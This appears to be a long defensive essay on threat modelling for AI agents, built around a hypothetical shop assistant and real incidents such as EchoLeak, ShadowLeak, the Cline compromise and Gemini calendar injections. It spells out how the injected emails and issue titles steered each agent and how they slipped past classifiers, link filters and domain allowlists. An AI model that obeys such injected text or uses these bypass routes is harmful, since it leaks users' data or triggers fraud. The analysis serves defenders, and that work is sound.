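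The figures in the last column are estimates, and changing a single assumption could change the ratings. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing their proposed defences would need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level skill, inside knowledge and months of work. If a single server were enough, the equipment score would rise from 1 to 2 and the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and all six threats rated medium would return to high.

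Google received the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. Google says in a statement in the paper that it extended user confirmations to more sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It reran the researchers' attacks with many variations but published no success rates. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that, by April 2026, governed confirmations, links and which tools may follow one another. Google can change those rules by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

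### Narrower tools and checks on each call

Several kinds of control work even when nobody recognises the attack. The simplest is to limit what the model can choose. The shop's refund tool currently accepts an order number and an amount. A narrower tool would accept only an item from the logged-in customer's orders and a reason from a fixed list, and ordinary code would calculate the amount. An injected instruction then couldn't make the tool refund another customer's order or set the amount. Narrowing the tool takes development time, and employees would have to handle unusual cases, such as a partial refund offered as an apology. The address tool is harder to narrow because customers need to enter new addresses, and an attacker's address is as valid as any other.

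Code should also check each call's actual arguments and the customer's identity before authorising it. Popular agent libraries don't do this by default. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, which will sometimes block an honest customer. The rules can't detect content-only manipulation such as the driver's remark, which passes every ownership check.

### Limits on where data can go

If the assistant can write only to the e-mail address on a customer's account, a stranger can't make it send an order record to another address. Blocking images from outside websites removes another way to send data out. The limit has to apply to the recipient as well as the type of connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where a system permits outgoing e-mail, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

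The shop would lose some convenience, since the assistant could no longer forward a question to a lamp manufacturer. Refund fraud would continue, because it doesn't require any data to leave the shop. An attacker could also change the address on the account first and then ask for the data, so the assistant should have no tool that edits the list of permitted recipients.

### Separating planning from untrusted text

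CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues from 2025, builds on the arrangement in which one model has tools and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it with temporal logic, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan fixes which tools to call and how results pass between them.
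2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the fact as a value and never shows the text to the planner.
4. Each value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

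Suppose a logged-in customer asks the shop to redirect her parcel and tell her when it will arrive. The plan takes the new address from her message and the date from the courier's reply. If the driver's remark somehow replaced the address, the new value would be labelled as coming from the courier. A policy that accepts only addresses supplied by the customer would then block the call, stopping the content-only attack that the ownership checks let through.

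The labels can't show whether a value is true. The courier is the proper source for the delivery date, so if the driver writes a false date, the assistant will pass it on. The same applies to any summary of untrusted text.

The design also depends on a trusted user, so it doesn't suit customers' e-mails, where the planner would have to plan from text that might contain the attack. The shop could use CaMeL for logged-in customers and answer e-mails only with general information and a link to log in.

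Reports conflict on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as stopping nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In Chang and colleagues' 40-case experiment, an agent protected by CaMeL completed barely a quarter of its tasks. The two evaluations may have used different models, tasks and policies, so the shop would have to measure completion on its own requests. It would also have to write a policy for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python's flexible data types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance that a plan will send data only where it is allowed to go.

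A simpler method tracks outside data for the whole session instead of for each value. Nassi and colleagues propose that once the assistant has used a tool that brings in outside data, it should be barred from starting other agents or saving anything to its long-term memory. The rule takes little code, but the shop's assistant reads outside text in nearly every conversation, so the rule would also block most of the useful work. Meta's Rule of Two has a similar drawback.

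### Keeping poisoned notes from becoming trusted

Retained state can undo both kinds of tracking, because the system may later treat a rule saved from a stranger's e-mail as the shop's own. Chang and colleagues conclude that the system therefore also needs controls on what it writes to memory and how it reuses what it has stored.

The shop could store each note with its sources and restore the labels whenever the assistant reads it. It could also replace free-text notes with fixed fields, such as preferred language and delivery day, which can't hold an instruction about refunds. These fields would omit details that some customers would like the assistant to remember. A false value can still get into a field, so the payment function should never rely on these fields.

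### Confirmation by a person

A person can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether a new address makes sense, but can only judge what the screen shows. The screen must therefore show every action the assistant proposes, not just the one the customer asked for.

Ordinary code, not the model, should write the confirmation question. Telepolis.pl's *Telefon przemówił po chińsku?* describes an attack in which Gemini asked for permission in Chinese, then asked a harmless question in English, and took the user's "yes" as consent to the hidden action. In the shop, ordinary code should display the order number, the old address and the new one next to a button outside the chat, so that the customer approves the values the software will save.

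Confirmation also takes time. If the shop pays 100 refunds a day and an employee spends two minutes checking each, the checks take more than three hours. After a few hundred honest claims, the employee will probably read less carefully. The shop should reserve confirmation for actions that it can't reverse or that exceed a limit, and make other actions easier to undo. For example, it could hold each address change for an hour and notify the customer at the e-mail address already on file. Nassi and colleagues suggest a similar countdown with a cancel button, but they didn't lower their risk estimates for it because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

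### The case for detectors and model training

None of these controls reliably prevents a false sentence in an answer. A detector might recognise the text that caused it, and a better-trained model might ignore that text. Both also help on routes that the team forgot to map, provided the detector sees the text, and neither requires the shop to give up a feature. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* reports that training on adversarial examples made its Gemini 2.5 models significantly more resistant, and argues that layers of defence push attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to spot. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that attacks Gemini continually, because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow.

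The evidence on attackers who adapt is less favourable. SecurityWeek reported in May 2025 that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. The defences had some value, since adapting didn't help in the other eight, but testing only with fixed attacks would have underestimated the success rate in those 16.

Two later attacks got past the protections in the live product. The security firm Miggo described one of them in January 2026, in which a calendar invitation led Gemini to summarise a user's private meetings and write the summary into a new event that the attacker could read. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says the instruction resembled a plausible user request. Google runs a separate model to detect malicious text, but according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses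 via calendar invites* (2026), it missed the attack because the wording looked harmless. Android Authority reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the attack worked despite the changes that followed the earlier invitation attacks.

The other attack came from SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works. Its researchers put instructions in message notifications, using foreign languages and links that the voice assistant processed without reading aloud. Google fixed this in November 2025 by improving its classifiers, as SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reported the following June. Google also fixed the flaw that Miggo found. These cases show that determined researchers could get past Google's defences, but not how many attacks those defences stopped.

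Training has clearly made models more resistant to such attacks since then, and the shop should use one of these models. It should also run a detector, which reduces the number of attacks that reach the assistant and can alert staff to a sender who keeps trying. But when the team records the remaining risk of a threat whose harm it can't undo, it should assume that the detector missed the attack and the model followed its instructions.

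### Choices for the shop assistant

| Threat | Control | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer splits refunds on one order | The payment function checks the order's total, and an employee decides above €100 | Claims spread over several orders or accounts | Payments developer |
| A stranger's e-mail changes another customer's address | The address tool works only on the logged-in customer's orders | An intruder who has the customer's password | Assistant developer |
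| A driver's remark replaces a customer's address | The tool accepts only an address from the customer, who confirms it on a separate screen | False delivery dates and other remarks that the assistant repeats | Assistant developer |
| Two e-mails become a refund rule | Notes have fixed fields, and the payment function ignores them | A false preference in a field | Manager of customer records |
| A photograph carries an instruction to the courier's agent | The damage report has fixed fields, and the shop labels the photograph as customer material | The courier's agent may still follow text in the photograph | Operations manager |

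The real document should name a person in the last column, with a date by which the control has to work. This owner accepts the remaining risk for the shop and should have the authority to switch the feature off. For the photograph, the owner mainly needs to ask the courier how its agent handles such material, because the shop can't fix the courier's system.

### Events that reopen the threat model

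A threat model describes the system as it was when the team finished the model, so certain events should reopen the affected part without anyone having to request a full review.

| Event | What the team checks again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Every channel paired with that action, and sequences in which the tool could break a rule |
| A new data source | Who can write to it, and every action it could cause |
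| A new memory feature | Who can influence what it stores, and whether the labels survive |
| A new model version or new standing instructions | Injection tests and task completion |
| An outside disclosure | Whether a version of the attack adapted to the shop gets past its controls |
| A false assumption | Every threat or struck-out pair that depended on it |

A new model version changes how often the assistant follows injected instructions, so success rates measured on the old version no longer apply. Limits in the payment function don't depend on the model, so a model change alone doesn't require retesting them.

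The shop can handle disclosures with a smaller version of Google's routine. According to Gavish, Google reproduces each newly published attack, checks whether the attack is already known, classifies it by technique and impact, and assigns it to an owner. Google then generates variants to test and retrain its defences. The shop could give one employee an hour a week to read new reports and rewrite any relevant attack for its own tools. After reading about the notification attack, for instance, the team should check whether the assistant ever writes its own approval requests.

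### Checks in the build pipeline

Software can detect some of these events in the code. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, an open-source tool that scans a program for models, tools, memory and the data that flows between them, then sorts the threats it finds by MAESTRO layer. In the paper's example, TITO scanned an assistant with five tools in about three seconds and listed nine threats. One was that unchecked text from users could reach a tool that runs system commands.

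A team can run TITO in its build pipeline, the set of automatic checks that every proposed code change must pass. TITO adds its findings to the proposal and blocks the change if a threat reaches a severity the team has chosen. Leath and Huang report that every tool-using agent they scanned had critical findings, so a full scan with a "critical" threshold would block every change to such an agent. TITO can instead compare the threats before and after a change and report only the new ones, such as those that appear when a developer gives the assistant a new tool.

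The article gives no rate of missed threats or false alarms, and no data to support its claim that developers who use TITO write safer code. Leath and Huang built TITO, and Huang created the MAESTRO framework. The tool covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, but it still produced 204 recommendations for a moderately complex agent, more than a small team could act on.

The shop should add checks that reflect its own rules. One script can repeat the test of three refunds on one order and block the change if the payment function pays out more than the order's price. Another can compare the assistant's tools and data sources with the list in the threat model and fail if the code contains any that are not listed. Neither script will detect a new version of the model or a change to the courier's tool description, because the shop's own code stays the same. The shop can fix the model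 version in its settings where the provider allows it, and store a copy of each outside tool description so that software can report any changes.

### Monitoring after release

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should expect some attacks to get through and prepare to detect and investigate them. They divide an application's work into eight stages and suggest what to record for each of 14 kinds of threat. To detect injections in tool replies, they recommend checking for unexpected fields, wrong data types and unusually long text. If the courier's remarks are normally one line long, the shop can stop a remark of 3,000 characters before the assistant reads it. They also recommend recording the source of each retrieved document, along with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes.

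The position paper doesn't measure how many attacks these signals would catch. Some signals, such as commanding language in a tool reply, depend on suspicious wording and would probably miss an instruction as ordinary as Miggo's. The paper also excludes flaws in conventional software, so the shop needs its own signals for logic attacks. It can monitor results more easily than wording, using measures such as refunds per hour, total refunds per customer, and parcels reported missing soon after an address change.

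For each tool call, the log should contain the arguments, the logged-in customer, the sources the assistant had read and the check that allowed the call. When someone publishes a new attack, the team can search the log for earlier signs of it. The log will contain customers' addresses, so the shop has to restrict access to it and delete entries after a set period. Someone also has to receive the alerts, including at night, and know how to switch off refunds.

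### When a round is finished

A team could go on adding threats indefinitely, so it should agree on a stopping point before it starts. For the shop, a round could be finished when:

- The map matches the code and a recording of the model's complete input during real tasks.
- Every pair of channel and action has either a threat or a written reason for its removal.
- Every threat above the agreed level has a working control, or an owner who has accepted the risk in writing.
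- Each control has passed a test with the control switched on, and the same attack or a direct call has succeeded with it switched off.
- The record gives the model version, the number of runs and the success rate for each injection test.
- Someone is responsible for noticing each reopening event.
- A colleague who took no part has spent an hour looking for further threats and found none that needs a new control.

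Testing with a control switched off as well as on matters because an attack that fails both times doesn't show whether the control works. Google evaluates its defences in the same two conditions, as Gavish describes. If the assistant ignores every test injection, the team can test the refund limit by calling the payment function directly with a forbidden refund.

The hour the colleague spends looking for attacks shows whether more work is worthwhile. If she finds only a reworded e-mail that the address tool already blocks, the team can add it to the tests and stop. The round continues if she finds that customers can change their account's e-mail address through a form nobody had mapped, because the limits on outgoing mail can then be bypassed.

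## How well past exercises foresaw real attacks

When a colleague spends an hour searching for attacks, that tests a threat model only against what one more person can think of. Later attacks are a better test, but the shop would have to wait years for enough of them. Researchers published predictions in 2023, long enough ago that we can compare them with the attacks that followed.

### The predictions of 2023

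*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023, revised that May) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, people had mostly assumed that an attacker would type into the chatbot directly. Greshake and colleagues took existing classifications of computer attacks and asked how text retrieved by a model could cause each kind of harm. They grouped the harms into six categories: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

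The researchers sorted attacks by threat rather than technique, so that the list would still apply after techniques and models improved. They also built a mock assistant that could search, read and send e-mail, use an address book and store notes. According to the paper, they did this before companies had released such products. They tried other attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

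The table compares the main predictions with later events. A dash marks a cell for which the studies discussed below give no case.

| Predicted threat | Early demonstration on a deployed product | Known malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of private data | Bing Chat, by May 2023 | Cline's publishing credentials, February 2026 |
| Fraud, malicious links and manipulated answers | Bing Chat, by May 2023 | A malware sample that asked AI analysts for a clean verdict, June 2025 |
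| Intrusion through a coding assistant | GitHub Copilot, by May 2023, though unreliably | Cline, February 2026 |
| Instructions that persist in memory | ChatGPT, September 2024 | Companies planting recommendations in assistants' memories, February 2026 |
| Messages that spread themselves | – | – |

The dates in the last column are the latest possible ones, because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. Some of the cases are mild. The malware sample is the failed prototype that McHugh used as an example. The memory case resembles dishonest advertising. Microsoft reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources.

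Still, the prediction about memory was quite specific. In the 2023 experiment, an injection made the mock assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until a user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it followed the injected instruction again. The customer notes would expose the shop to the same sequence.

Of the predicted attacks, self-spreading messages have the least evidence of real use. Greshake and colleagues had their mock assistant read an e-mail containing a malicious instruction, look up the user's contacts and forward the instruction to them, but the assistant couldn't reach real mailboxes. Nassi and colleagues included a worm of this kind in their 2025 risk assessment of Google's Gemini assistants, so researchers still took the threat seriously, but the assessment doesn't show that anyone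 had released one.

This forecast may look more successful than it was, because almost any serious attack on a computer fits under a heading as broad as "intrusion". People remember the paper because much of it turned out to be right, whereas failed predictions from the same year are harder to find. A fair estimate of how well experts foresee attacks would have to count both. The paper covers only injection, so it would not have helped Meta prevent the takeovers of Instagram accounts through its support assistant.

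More encouragingly, nearly three years passed between the paper and the Cline compromise. A company that took the list seriously in 2023 had time to redesign its software, even though it couldn't know which product would be attacked first or how.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one e-mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

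The attacker's message looked like an ordinary business e-mail but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. The instructions led it to put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. When the answer appeared on screen, the employee's software requested the image automatically, and the request carried the details to the attacker through one of Microsoft's own services. The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

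Microsoft had several controls that might have stopped this.

| Control | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The e-mail was phrased as a request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The link used a less common format that the filter didn't recognise |
| A list of domains from which the page could load images | A Microsoft Teams preview service was on the list and would fetch an outside address for anyone who supplied one |

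The e-mail also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the e-mail, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. According to McHugh, the e-mail was long and repeated its instructions under many topic headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the employee asked about.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no cases in which the flaw had been exploited against customers.

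Much of the EchoLeak attack had precedents. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues warned about assistants that read instructions in an e-mail, access personal data and send it out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, using a vulnerability discovered in February 2024. A phishing e-mail made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim found EchoLeak.

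Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" from a production system. That claim is too strong, because the earlier Copilot flaw also allowed data theft and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. Still, removing the need for a click seems to have made the attack considerably more dangerous, since many employees would ignore a strange link.

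Microsoft had clearly foreseen this class of attack, because it had built a classifier specifically for it. Its controls didn't account for the route, which combined an unusual link format with a trusted Microsoft Teams service that would pass a request on to any address. Neither the format nor the service had much to do with language models. An engineer who knew nothing about injection could have found the problem with the service by asking whether any permitted domain would contact other domains on request.

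The shop can ask that question about its own chat window. Suppose the window loads images only from the shop's website and the courier's. If the courier's website has a preview function that accepts any web address, the restriction doesn't stop data from reaching an attacker. The team can discover this without knowing about EchoLeak, but it has to examine what each permitted site can do. If the threat model lists only "images limited to trusted domains", the team has no reason to examine those sites.

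Reddy and Gujral also match each step of EchoLeak to headings in earlier security lists, including OWASP's. For instance, they place the e-mail under prompt injection and the unfiltered link under insecure output handling. The old headings were broad enough to describe the attack afterwards, but someone working through them in 2024 might not have thought to combine the steps.

### ShadowLeak and longer chains

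A flaw of the same class, ShadowLeak, soon appeared in another company's product. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an e-mail with visually hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. There was no known campaign against real users.

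EchoLeak and ShadowLeak sent data out by different routes, which affects how they can be detected. In EchoLeak, the employee's software started the transfer by requesting an image, and a Microsoft service then contacted the attacker's server. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have no trace of it. A defender who had studied EchoLeak and started checking employees' web traffic could still have missed ShadowLeak.

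Greshake and colleagues had also warned of this route, noting that a model able to retrieve web addresses could send information to an attacker simply by requesting one. They identified the dangerous feature but did not predict how its location would affect monitoring.

Attacks now also involve more steps. McHugh cites research by Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, who divided attacks into seven stages and compared 36 studies and incidents. Those from 2023 covered two or three stages, but by early 2026 a substantial share covered four or more. Foreseeing each step separately is therefore less useful than it used to be, and a team has to ask what each step would make possible next.

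### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025 its developers added an agent to their public GitHub project that used Anthropic's Claude to read each new problem report and help sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in the title of a report could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent didn't hold the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline, so this alone would not have let the attacker publish anything. But the project's automated jobs shared a cache, which stored files so that each job didn't have to download them again. Code running in the sorting job could replace files in the cache. The job that built Cline's nightly releases later loaded those files, and it did hold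 the publishing credentials.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. He received no adequate response and published his findings on 9 February. Cline then quickly removed the agent but did not invalidate every exposed credential in time. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users had not asked for. Users downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available.

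The attacker probably obtained the credential by the route Khan had described. The damage was smaller than it could have been because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The same access would have let the attacker distribute password-stealing software.

As with EchoLeak, this class of attack was already known. One of the six documented attacks that Chang and colleagues classified also began with an issue in a public GitHub project, and security engineers knew that attackers could tamper with shared build caches. The combination of the two was unexpected. Keeping the publishing credentials away from the agent looks like a sensible limit on its authority, but the developers had left the agent a way to influence another job that had those credentials.

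A team could find such a connection by following the map's fifth step, which is to list what the agent keeps between tasks. The cache belonged on that list, even though nobody had designed it as the agent's memory. As with the shop's customer notes, the team would ask which other program will later read what the agent has written, and with what authority.

The case also shows that a threat model makes no difference if nobody acts on it, even if it describes the attack exactly. Khan had worked out the whole chain and its consequences nearly seven weeks before the unauthorised release. Publishing his findings may also have helped the attacker, although withholding them would have left Cline's users exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

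### A STRIDE study that checked its own predictions

EchoLeak and Cline are single cases, chosen because something went wrong. *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a whole list of threats and tests it on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services.

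The paper first considers who might be malicious: the GPT (meaning its developer), the user, or both. It then identifies five channels through which data passes: conversation, files, the network, program commands, and authentication to other services. Finally, it applies STRIDE's six categories and finds 26 possible attacks, which it calls attack vectors. Many are the same kind of attack counted again for a different malicious party, so the list has only 15 named entries.

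The researchers report validating 19 of the 26 attacks, at least in part. For example, they built a GPT that was supposed to check users' grammar but copied their personal details into a file. Another behaved normally until someone uploaded a certain type of document and asked for changes, then offered a file that simulated malware. They left some other attacks untested to avoid harming the real service.

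19 / 26 ≈ 73%

This percentage is weak evidence of how well the exercise anticipated attacks, because the people who wrote the predictions also chose the tests and the criteria for success, and they counted partial success. One entry concerns a user who denies an action. As evidence, the researchers showed that the identifier of the computer running their commands changed between conversations, and they inferred that the platform may have weak logs. But the platform might well record the user's account elsewhere, so the test does not fully support the entry.

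Discovery by other people is stronger evidence than the researchers' own tests because outsiders don't know or care what is on the list. If one of them later finds one of the 26 attacks in real use, the researchers can't have shaped the result. Outside discoveries can also reveal attacks missing from the list, which researchers can't find by testing their own predictions, although those tests can show that some predictions are wrong.

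The paper's classification of attackers has one such gap, because it considers a malicious GPT, a malicious user and both together, but sets aside the case in which both are honest. Both may be honest in an indirect injection, where the attacker is someone who wrote a web page or e-mail that the model reads. The nearest entry describes a malicious user who creates deceptive websites for a GPT's searches to find. It is mainly about misleading the people who read the results, although Greshake and colleagues had shown two years earlier that such pages could be used to control the model.

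The shop's team could easily reproduce this gap by listing only the assistant and its customers as possible attackers, which would leave out the courier's driver. The map's column that shows who can write to each channel prevents this.

A fairer test would fix the list of predicted attacks on a set date. A year later, someone who had not written the list would collect the attacks that others had since reported against the same kind of system and count how many it had described. A matching heading alone should not count, because one as broad as "Information disclosure" would cover EchoLeak without describing how the attack worked.

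### How many threats teams find

Researchers can measure omissions sooner by giving several teams the same system and comparing their lists with one that experts have prepared. They usually calculate two figures:

precision = valid threats the team listed / all threats the team listed

recall = valid threats the team listed / all valid threats on the experts' list

Low precision means that the team wasted time on threats that don't apply, but low recall matters more when the aim is to anticipate attacks, because it means that the team missed many threats that do apply.

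The best-known study of this kind is *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). In it, 57 students in the final year of a computer science master's degree worked in teams to apply STRIDE to the design of an ordinary software system. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct (precision), but they found only about 36% of the threats that the researchers knew about (recall). They found about 1.8 valid threats per hour.

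Students with little practice may do worse than professionals, and people who know a system well may notice things that a diagram doesn't show. But the participants had recently been taught the method and had no release deadline. The figures are a reasonable warning against trusting one team's list, but they don't estimate what the shop's team would miss.

They also suggest an inexpensive improvement. If two teams each found 36% of the threats, and one team's findings had no connection with the other's, together they would find

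1 − (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 59%

The real gain would be smaller, because teams tend to notice the same obvious threats. The shop could still have the assistant's developers and the refunds employee write separate lists before they meet, because the first few suggestions for a joint list are likely to influence the rest.

Teams may be better or worse at foreseeing attacks on software that uses a language model than on ordinary software. Injection is now so well known that few teams would forget it altogether, but a team may not think of every channel that can carry one, and it has less experience to draw on. Most studies of language-model systems have not measured how well teams foresee attacks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked developers for opinions on a finished report, and Adamov and colleagues tested software tools, not people. The 36% is therefore best treated as evidence of how thorough people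 are in general, and it is still uncertain how well it applies to agents.

### When practitioners' votes meet incident records

Lists such as OWASP's combine the judgement of many people, so they should miss less than a single team would. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications is the first to compare that judgement with records of what went wrong.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that the project built automatic classifiers to sort them. Practitioners' votes determined three quarters of each ranking and the incidents one quarter, because the project's leaders were concerned that one unusual year of data could otherwise outweigh the experience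 of hundreds of people.

The two disagreed most clearly about prompt injection and misinformation.

| Heading | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close to the record | Close to the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Close to the record | Close to the vote | 3 |

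Misinformation, which here means a false or unsupported output that a person or system then relies on, had the widest gap of any heading. Invicti suggests that practitioners still picture a person reading a wrong answer, whereas an agent may act on it. In the shop, an assistant that invented a refund rule could issue refunds under it without any attacker.

This is a useful correction for a team made up mostly of security specialists, who may focus on attackers and overlook errors. It is less helpful for comparing kinds of attack. Even if accidents outnumber attacks in a record of both, attacks may still be common and harmful.

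The final ranking is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because votes carry three quarters of the weight and so it mainly reflects what practitioners believe. A team that ranks injection first and then finds it first on OWASP's list has learned that others share its view. To test that view, the team would have to check the incident record separately, where injection would not appear in the top ten.

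### Why there are so few recorded injections

OWASP explains the low number by saying that fewer successful attacks reach public databases because "teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This could be true, but the incident count can't confirm it. If we take a high count as evidence of a serious threat and a low count as evidence of good defence, no count could ever show that the threat is small.

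The explanation also fits poorly with other statements from the project. Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs OWASP's work on generative AI, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both can be true if companies limit the damage by other means, such as restricting what agents can do. But then there should be evidence of many attempts that those restrictions stopped, but public vulnerability databases don't normally record failed attempts.

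Another possible explanation is that the risk has been low so far. Criminals may have little reason to write a subtle injection when ordinary phishing works or when, as with Instagram, they can ask an assistant for access. The absence of known victims of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak fits this explanation. McHugh's evidence fits too, since he could point to only one malware sample from the wild with an injection aimed at AI analysis, although his paper wasn't a count of all incidents.

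However, those cases also show how easily an injection can escape detection. EchoLeak would have looked like a broken image, and the assistant had instructions not to name the e-mail responsible. ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the victim's own network. The answers in Lan and colleagues' experiment rarely revealed the attack. The value of a company's statement that it knows of no exploitation therefore depends on whether its logs could have revealed any.

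Poor reporting would reduce the count further. Vulnerability databases are designed for flaws in products that many people use. If a stranger tricks the shop's assistant into paying a refund, the shop has no product to register and little reason to publicise the loss. It may also mistake the attack for an employee's error or ordinary refund fraud, and record it that way.

Classifying attacks is also difficult because injection is a method of attack, while some other headings describe an attack's result. Reddy and Gujral spread the steps of EchoLeak over several OWASP headings, including prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. If a classifier assigned such an incident only to information disclosure, it would add to that total and be left out of the total for injection. According to McHugh, analysts also often record an injection as a piece of text without breaking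 it into parts, so two analysts may disagree on whether two attacks are of the same kind.

A simple calculation shows how much these factors can hide:

recorded injections = successful attacks × share noticed × share reported × share classified as injection

Suppose that 1,000 attacks succeed, the victims notice 10%, report 20% of those, and half of the reports end up under injection. The database would contain

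1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 cases

It would also contain ten if only 20 attacks succeeded, the victims noticed all of them and reported half, and every report was classified correctly. These figures are invented, but nobody has published reliable real ones, so the same count could mean either a minor nuisance or a serious hidden problem.

We can conclude little from the incident record about how often injection succeeds. There is good evidence that victims can miss attacks and that records can misclassify them. There is much less evidence that large numbers of attacks are going unnoticed, and the gap in the data does not prove that they are. Vulnerability records also include flaws that nobody exploited, such as EchoLeak, so they can overstate actual harm as well as understate it.

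Better data would have to come from the companies that run assistants, which could publish how many attacks their controls blocked, how many succeeded and how they identified the cause. The shop can start with its own losses by having an employee check, whenever it investigates a missing parcel or a disputed refund, which e-mails, notes and courier remarks the assistant read before it acted. Without that check, the shop might blame the courier for a parcel that an injected instruction sent to the wrong address.

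## Why no list of attack classes can be shown complete

With better incident records, a team could see which attacks it had missed so far, but not whether any remain. A list of attack classes might be complete, but nobody could confirm it. There are too many possible inputs to search, the list may omit a property that matters, the system will gain features nobody has designed yet, and attackers look for whatever the defenders left out.

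### Too many inputs to search

The most direct proof would be to try every input. If a model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 50 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, is

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Damianakis and Psounis use this estimate to rule out brute-force search. A computer testing a billion texts a second would need more than 10²³³ years.

The number is less discouraging than it looks, because nearly all of these texts are gibberish and many of the rest are rewordings of each other. A limit on refunds works the same however an attack is worded. Damianakis and Psounis suspect that successful injections lie in a small number of dense regions, one for each way of constructing an attack, with wide gaps between them. If so, a search that keeps rewording known attacks will rarely reach a new region.

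Part of this idea has been tested on 4,663 attack templates. A language model converted each template to a point, with an instruction to represent how the text was built rather than what was requested. Software then grouped the points without using the taxonomy's labels. The groups' agreement with the labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. But when two templates from different benchmarks used identical techniques, they fell into the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, so each benchmark's wording still strongly influenced the grouping. Even a much better map would show only regions from which someone has already collected an attack.

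### Properties missing from the list

A list that divides attacks into those that use text and those that don't is complete by definition, but it doesn't help anyone choose a control. The nine dimensions that Chang and colleagues use are complete in the same sense, because every injection is either visible or hidden, conditional or unconditional, and so on, and therefore fits one of the 512 configurations. Two injections with the same configuration can still need different controls, as the leaks through an image and through a link do.

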